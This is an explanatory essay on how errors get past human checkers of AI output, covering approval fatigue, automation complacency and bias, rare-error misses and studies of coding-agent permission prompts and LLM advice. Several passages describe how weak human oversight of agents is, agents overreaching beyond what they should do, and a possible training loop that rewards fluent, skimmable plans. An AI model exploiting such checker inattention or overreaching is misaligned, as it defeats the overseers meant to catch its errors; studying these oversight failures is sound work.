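# How errors get through when people stop checking AI output

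## What a human check does, and what it means to remove it

A human check is the point in an automated process where a person, the checker, inspects an AI system's output and can accept it, correct it or stop it. Many deployed AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. That figure doesn't measure how closely the checkers inspect the output.

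A shop might use a language model to answer refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model reads the message and the order record, works out whether the shop's policy allows a refund, and drafts a reply. Occasionally it refuses a claim that the policy allows or approves one that it doesn't.

### Four arrangements

The shop could have a clerk read and approve every draft before it goes out. It could send replies automatically while the clerk watches them on a screen, ready to halt or change one. It could send everything and have the clerk check a sample at the end of the week. Or it could check nothing and learn of an error only when a customer complains. Customers whom the model wrongly refused may well complain, but most of those it wrongly paid won't.

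People in the field describe these arrangements with a metaphor. In the version in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person who approves each decision is "in the loop", a person who monitors and handles exceptions is "on the loop", and a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance is "over the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the metaphor hides more than it reveals, and ask instead what would happen if the person did nothing. If the clerk does nothing, no replies go out when each one needs approval, but they keep going out when the clerk only monitors.

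An audit after the fact works differently from both, because it can change only later decisions. If the shop holds the day's replies overnight and the clerk reviews them before they go out, the clerk can still stop any of them despite the delay. Once the refusal has reached the customer with the broken kettle, an audit may lead the shop to apologise, but it can't stop that reply. An audit also finds few of the individual errors. A clerk who samples 5% of replies and spots four in five of the mistakes among them will find 4% of all the mistakes. The audit is useful because it shows the shop how often the model goes wrong and on what, so that someone can fix the instructions.

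According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, each arrangement fails in a different way. Approval is the strongest check but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Review of overall performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the three according to the stakes. The shop, for example, might have the clerk approve every refund above £200, monitor the smaller ones and audit a sample of all refunds.

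Approval is hardest to keep up with agents, since one task can involve hundreds of actions. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, but people opted out. The same work therefore overstates the problem when it calls approval of each action in a long task impossible by construction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

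Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to monitoring, without a loss of oversight. The interruptions suggest that people are watching at least some of the time. But the number of interruptions can't show whether people caught the errors that mattered, and people interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

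### Checks that survive only on paper

A shop can also lose a check without deciding to remove it. If refund requests double while the clerk's hours stay the same, the clerk may end up clicking "approve" every four seconds. That is too little time to check a reply, though the process diagram still shows a person approving each one.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to check the AI's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this happens with agents. The user is trying to get work done and is also supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe. As approval requests accumulate, the user stops paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known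 as approval fatigue.

The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who approves decisions without judging them could satisfy that wording. The same clerk would not provide the effective oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In Baum and Laux's view, a person who only monitors the system, but is prepared and able to step in, may protect the customer better than one who must approve every decision and does so without judging it.

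*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a measurement of how weak a nominal check can get. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact percentages call for some caution, because the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the figures to justify handing most approvals to an AI reviewer (a model that checks another model's output in place of a person or before one). The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this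 is much weaker evidence, because most commands are harmless and a perfect checker would approve nearly all of them too.

### Names for the errors

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two habits behind such lapses. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely than needed because it is usually right, and so missing its failures. Automation bias means using the system's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself.

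Suppose the shop's model puts a red flag on suspicious claims, and the clerk now looks only at flagged ones. A customer claims twice for the same kettle, no flag appears, and the clerk pays twice. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The next day the model recommends refusing a claim as too late, and the clerk refuses it, although the order record shows that the parcel arrived last week. This is a commission error, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, so the clerk's errors won't always fit clearly into one category or the other.

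Even an attentive clerk would miss some mistakes. A plausible error is a wrong output that has the form and surface quality of a right one, such as a polite, well-organised refusal that cites a returns rule the shop does not have. In software, the reviewer often checks a pull request, which is a code change that a programmer submits for review before anyone merges it. A plausible error in a pull request also passes the tests in use.

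### Counting what gets through

Write p for the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, and d for the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the check stops. The check misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the share of all outputs that are wrong and reach the user anyway is

p(1 − d).

These are the escaped errors. A check also has a false-alarm rate, f, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. This rate is not in the formula, but false alarms take up the shop's time and delay correct replies to customers.

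Suppose a shop's AI model gets 10 in every 100 customer replies wrong. A clerk who checks the replies catches 80% of the errors, so 2 wrong replies reach customers. The shop then buys a better model that gets only 2 in 100 wrong. The clerk now sees an error every fifty replies instead of every ten, and catches only 33% of them. The share of replies that reach customers with errors falls from 2% to 1.34% (2% × 0.67), so the average customer is better off even though the check has become much worse.

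But the new model is cheap to run, and the shop has it answer 300 messages for every 100 the old system answered. Six of the 300 replies are wrong. The clerk stops about two, and about four reach customers. The error rate after checking has fallen by a third, but twice as many customers get a wrong answer.

| Arrangement | Replies | Wrong | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, clerk checks | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
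| New model, clerk checks | 100 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| New model, clerk checks, triple output | 300 | 6 | 1.98 | 4.02 |
| New model, nobody checks | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New model, nobody checks, triple output | 300 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

At the old volume, the new model without a clerk lets through the same number of errors as the old model did with a careful one. So removing a check doesn't have to leave users worse off if the model has improved enough. Whether the errors a clerk would still catch justify the clerk's wages depends on what an error costs, which the formula leaves out. At triple the volume, the clerk would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to keep the number that get through at 2.

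I made up the size of the drop in the catch rate, but its direction has experimental support.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that when targets were rarer, people labelling items missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements lowered the miss rate in almost every other condition but not in this one, because a group tends to miss a target when most of its members do. A better model probably also makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that the clerk used to catch easily, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are plausible ones.

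### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea that a better machine can make people worse at checking it is more than forty years old. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hard ones, and takes on the new duties of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

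Taking over requires skills that fade without use. When an experienced operator changes a setting, a few small adjustments move the process smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also needs a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

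People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour before their attention stops being effective. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Keeping a log doesn't help much either, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas a plausible error in AI output is hard to notice.

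The plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis it could overrule the computer's. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

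The refund clerk's position differs from the operator's in some ways. Nothing gets out of control while the clerk thinks, and an order record can settle many disputes whether the clerk or the model is the better judge of refunds. But the model handles the routine claims and passes on the complicated ones, so the clerk gradually forgets what an ordinary refund looks like. The first clerks to supervise the model at least learned the work by doing it, which their successors may not. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plants whose monitors had once been manual operators, because the systems relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

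Her paper is an argument supported by other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged the concerns she raised still unresolved and linked them to later accidents with automated systems. He also cited an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the argument to AI agents, but theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence about agents as still emerging.

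Bainbridge saw only one situation in which operators stay competent without special effort, which is when frequent alarms give them plenty of practice. Systems that rarely need a person may therefore need the most spending on that person's training. For the shop, that would mean paying to train the clerk just when the new model makes the clerk seem unnecessary.

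## Why people stop watching a system that is usually right

Bainbridge blamed poor monitoring on displays where very little happens. Experiments in the 1990s found that busy people monitor badly too, because they attend to their other work instead of an automated system that rarely seems to need help.

The refund clerk is in this position, with a phone to answer and a pile of returned parcels to handle as well as the model's drafts to check. Ignoring the phone or the parcels causes visible trouble, but skimming a draft usually doesn't. After a few hundred good drafts, reading one closely feels like taking time away from the phone, so the clerk skims a little more each week without ever deciding to stop checking.

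### Flight simulators and radar screens

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) first measured this effect experimentally in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They simultaneously did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and were responsible for monitoring the aircraft's systems. An automated routine did most of the monitoring, so on that task they only had to notice the malfunctions it missed.

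For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For the others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. The first group noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, and the second noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, participants noticed nearly every malfunction the routine missed, however reliable it was.

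The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other tasks and the routine's performance never changed. Consistent performance seems to have mattered more than good performance, because the constant condition included people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, too many for it to count as usually right. If this carries over to AI, a model with the same modest error rate every week may be harder to supervise than one that is conspicuously worse on some days.

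Even the better routine failed on about one malfunction in eight, which gave people many reminders that it was fallible. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once, which removed most of those reminders. More people missed that failure when they also had manual tasks to do, and more missed it late in the session than early.

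Eye-tracking shows more directly where attention goes. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman had air traffic controllers work a simulated radar display with an aid that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed to warn them of a conflict, controllers were worse at spotting it than when they had no aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less.

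Putting an automated task where people have to look doesn't necessarily make them notice its failures. *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (Duley and colleagues, 1997) tested this by laying the monitoring display over the tracking display, which participants couldn't avoid watching, and they still missed failures. Similarly, if a log shows that the clerk had a reply open for eight seconds, the clerk may still have been thinking about the parcels instead of checking the reply.

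Experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. Simple practice here means more hours with a system that mostly works. The section on what helps people catch errors covers a different kind of practice, training in which people encounter the system's failures.

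### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the whole concept of complacency in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that it is a folk label that seems to explain a missed failure but only renames it. An investigator sees that the crew missed something, infers that they were complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason they missed it, so no evidence could show the explanation to be wrong.

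This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, but it is much less convincing against the experiments, which don't infer the cause of a miss from the miss itself. Parasuraman and colleagues could have found that people did just as badly with only one task, and Metzger and Parasuraman could have found that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar as often as everyone else. Either result would have been evidence against the attention account. The objection does show why a firm learns little from writing "the reviewer was complacent" in an incident report, and why it would be more useful to record how many other jobs the reviewer had that afternoon and how long it had been since the last error.

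Neville Moray's objection is harder to answer. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argued that missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was looking too little. A person watching several displays ought to look less often at the reliable ones, so they will sometimes miss a failure even if they divide their attention as well as anyone could. To show that they were complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that they looked less often.

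Suppose the clerk has time to read only 20 of every 100 drafts closely, and the two wrong drafts could be anywhere among the 100. Even if the clerk catches every error in those 20, four in five errors will get through on average. The clerk is not at fault for these misses, because the shop set the hours.

Moray's argument rules out treating the 33% detection rate in the flight simulator as a measure of negligence, since nobody had calculated what an ideal monitor would have caught. It explains less well why participants in the constant condition did so badly overall, because some of them were monitoring a routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions and so had good reason to keep looking.

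Rational inattention also depends on knowing the error rate, and a checker learns about errors mainly by catching them. If the model gets 10 replies in 100 wrong and the clerk catches five, the error rate looks like 5% to the clerk. The clerk relaxes and catches only three of the ten errors in the next 100 replies, so the model seems to have improved. Each step is sensible given what the clerk has seen, but the clerk's estimate of the error rate gets further from the truth unless complaints or an audit correct it.

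### Rare errors are harder to find

People also miss rare things when they have only one task and what they are checking stays in view, so competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using artificial X-ray images of baggage. Observers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and about 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Researchers call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

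People who rarely find a target tend to give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) add another cause of missed targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If the conclusion in their title is right, the prevalence effect and complacency have more in common than their separate literatures suggest, since in both cases the person's attention is elsewhere.

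The two kinds of experiment fit different kinds of human check. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in the classic vigilance studies watch for a signal that appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist studies an image that stays visible until they choose to move on. A clerk who approves each draft is more like the radiologist, and one who watches replies go out automatically is more like the person in the flight simulator.

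The best evidence that the effect reaches experts comes from breast cancer screening, where mammogram readers find only three or four cancers in every thousand women. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, gave expert readers the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of them in the clinic, where cancer was rare, and 12% in a test where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the difference can't come from some tumours being harder to see.

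Players of a baggage-screening game had 78 illegal items to look for. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each one was to recognise.

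Later work has qualified the original finding. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" two hundred times in a row may press it again before they finish looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes the effect to this kind of habitual response in some circumstances, but calls the effect itself very robust. In experiments, observers who were allowed to correct their last answer could catch their own mistakes. An "undo" button that works for a few seconds after each approval might therefore let a clerk fix some errors with little effort, but only those the clerk notices right after approving.

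Other errors have been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, by mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also raised false alarms. This may be related to the flight simulator result, where people also caught more problems when the rate of problems kept changing.

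All of these experiments asked people to find an object in an image. A wrong refund reply contains no such object, and the clerk may have to compare it with an order record to notice the error. We can reasonably expect people to miss more errors in text too when errors are rare, but the size of the effect could be quite different from the 7% against 30% seen with images.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

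Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how an AI's quality affects people doing work close to their own jobs. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications. Dell'Acqua compared these assessments with the applicants' scores on an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had recommendations from one of two AIs, one right about 85% of the time and the other about 75%.

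The recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. They spent less time on each application and were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it over time. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

The experiment measured the quality of the final decision, whereas the flight simulator study measured only whether people noticed failures, so the experiment is a useful test of Moray's objection. A recruiter might sensibly accept slightly worse decisions in return for less work. But the employer wanted good decisions, and would still have got better ones with the worse AI.

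This doesn't mean firms should choose mediocre models. The two AIs were only ten points apart, and both were wrong often enough that an attentive recruiter could improve on them. A recruiter who blindly copies an AI that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time. The danger comes from systems that are accurate enough that people relax but still make more mistakes than their users can tolerate. Some of the recruiters' errors also came from accepting bad recommendations, which the next section covers.

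### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide a large natural test because they ask their users for permission many times a day. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action that an agent might ask to take, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

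Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain this. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve at least one type of action with little scrutiny (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). The same developer can read the code closely but barely glance at the commands that produced it. Developers seem to divide their attention between tasks, much as in the flight simulator, and to favor the code because they have to hand it in. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

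Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Hearing about problems presumably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

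These are self-reported habits from volunteers who may not represent developers in general, and they can't show how many bad actions got through. An experiment by Yan comes closer to measuring that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 113 people in the experiment supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less of the overreach than asking them to approve each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer.

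Anthropic's figures show that Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so people who click through permission prompts are capable of saying no. Part of the difference must come from what they are judging, because users may disagree with a plan's approach to the work, while most commands are routine. But users also see a plan only once, while they are thinking about the task, whereas permission prompts keep appearing after their attention has moved to something else.

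Many users have gone further and stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. These users have decided that the prompts aren't worth answering, whereas the clerk drifted into inattention. Moray's argument would support their decision.

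Anthropic's earlier usage study gives some support for that choice. Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Reading every routine request, such as one to list the files in a folder, would be a poor use of time. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

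But people who cut back on checking sensibly would still check most closely where a mistake would do the most harm, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Wu and colleagues' respondents guarded sensitive files more closely than internet access. Yet developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had other protections that made this reasonable. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also looked less closely at the requests that remained, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with more safeguards.

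Habit also makes approvals harder to interpret, because a click looks the same whether the user has judged an action safe or is just tired. In 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that scrutiny depended on time pressure as well as on trust and the consequences of the action. They advise against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that offers to stop asking after the tenth "yes" may turn approvals given out of fatigue or time pressure into a permanent setting.

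### Whether agents push people out

Mitchell and colleagues extend this worry to training in their August 2026 position paper. Developers often treat approvals and completed tasks as signs that an agent is doing well, and may train later versions on them. If they do, a tired user who approves a fluent but mistaken plan helps reward fluency. Over time, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then become even less watchful, making their approvals even less reliable as evidence that the agent is doing well.

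The paper presents this as a potential loop and doesn't report measuring it in a deployed agent. Each step is plausible on its own. The loop would weaken if the developer compared approvals with an independent record of whether the action was correct, as the paper recommends.

The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that agents are much more demanding to follow, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. It adds that agents change too quickly for anyone to settle into good habits. This is reasonable but probably too gloomy about habits. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, so they have learned something, even if it isn't how to read permission prompts.

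Developers may have learned to watch for an agent getting the task wrong more than for it doing something dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, which is also a reason to expect people to miss them. And a developer who wants a working login page will soon notice an agent building the wrong page, but has much less reason to notice that it read the password file along the way.

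## Why people follow wrong advice

Inattention can explain why the refund clerk paid twice for one kettle, an omission error. It explains less well why the clerk refused a claim that the model had wrongly marked as too late, a commission error. The model's output had drawn the clerk's attention to that claim, and the clerk could have checked it by reading one date.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives three causes of automation bias. People save mental effort where they can, and accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. They assume the machine knows more than they do or analyses the facts better. They also treat it as a colleague who shares responsibility for the result, so they do less themselves, as people often do in groups.

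The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Putting the delivery date next to the draft would help a clerk who is saving effort, but would do little for one who assumes the model has already taken the date into account. A clerk who feels the model shares the blame might need a manager to say plainly that it doesn't.

### Pilots, students and mammogram readers

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave professional crews conflicting signs of an engine fire. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition and recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those with paper. A quarter of crews might therefore have made the mistake even with a paper checklist,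 and the electronic checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points. Crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding, which fits the idea that they were saving effort.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed without any alert, for example by loading the wrong altitude. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Later, a false engine-fire warning came on while the other instruments stayed normal, and every pilot who saw it responded by shutting down the healthy engine. They had some reason to, because an aircraft can fly on one engine and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. But they also tended to remember other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Checkers who are later asked why they approved something may also give sincere but unreliable answers.

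Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) came closer to separating the causes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave students a simpler flight task, some with a computer aid and some without, and told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Students with the aid still missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time. Students who believed the instructions had no reason to trust the aid over the gauges. The more natural explanation is that following the aid took almost no effort, unlike reading a gauge.

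Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In breast screening, software can mark suspicious areas of a mammogram for a human reader. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, gave 20 readers a set of mammograms with the software's marks and 19 others the same set without them. Readers who had the marks detected 21% of the cancers the software had failed to mark, compared with 46% for those who didn't. These are strictly omission errors, but the readers had the image in front of them and were looking for cancer, so they seem to have taken an unmarked area as advice that nothing was there.

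*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later mammogram experiment that used explicit advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

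Experience therefore helped more here than it does against complacency, probably because experienced readers form their own opinion and can weigh the suggestion against it. Even so, the best readers were wrong more often than right. A refund clerk who has handled hundreds of claims without the model would have the same partial protection, but one who started the job with the model might not.

### Doctors who knew that AI makes mistakes

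A language model can give fluent reasons for its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. They intended the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

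The physicians who got the planted errors averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%.

The raw gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjustment uses a statistical model to estimate how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects that affect the score. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group stronger than the other. The adjustment widened the gap, so the group that got the errors was probably slightly stronger to begin with, which hid part of the harm.

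Even this group received sound advice on half of its cases. If that advice helped both groups equally, the raw gap implies a loss of about 23 points on each case with a planted error. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the bad advice, and the loss among those who read it was presumably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, however. It compares good advice with flawed advice, so physicians with the flawed advice may still have done better than they would have done alone. Nor was there an untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that added a nudge to such training.)

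*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar split with a different kind of decision aid. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the aid than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence didn't vary with whether the aid was right.

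### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who worked without AI. They used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first study, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% of those on which it was set to give the wrong one,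 whether or not they consulted it. When they did consult it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure is a poor measure of the harm, because many of those who adopted a wrong answer would have made the same mistake by themselves. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It means wrong advice kept people from solving about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. This understates the effect on people who read the advice, because participants didn't consult the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles.

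Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave then pooled their three studies and a small online sample, 1,372 people in all. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7.1%. Shaw and Nave call adopting the wrong answer "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it. But the data show only which answer people gave, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

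### What pay and feedback changed

The third study tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

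The doubling looks less impressive beside accuracy on a puzzle that each participant had to solve without the chatbot. Pay and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, while accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice therefore left people about 12 points below their unaided accuracy without pay and feedback, and about 19 points below it with them. The difference between those gaps may be due to chance, because the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person. But nothing here suggests that the advice became less harmful, and people seem to have tried harder on all the puzzles.

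Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". The paid participants still fell well short of that. Feedback also let them discover within a few minutes that the chatbot was often wrong, an advantage few checkers have. The refund clerk might learn of a mistaken refusal weeks later, if the customer complains at all. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so a firm can't tell from this study whether a bonus alone would help.

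### Giving up "I don't know"

Checkers can usually pass a case to someone else if they recognise that they don't know the answer, but AI advice seems to make that recognition less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

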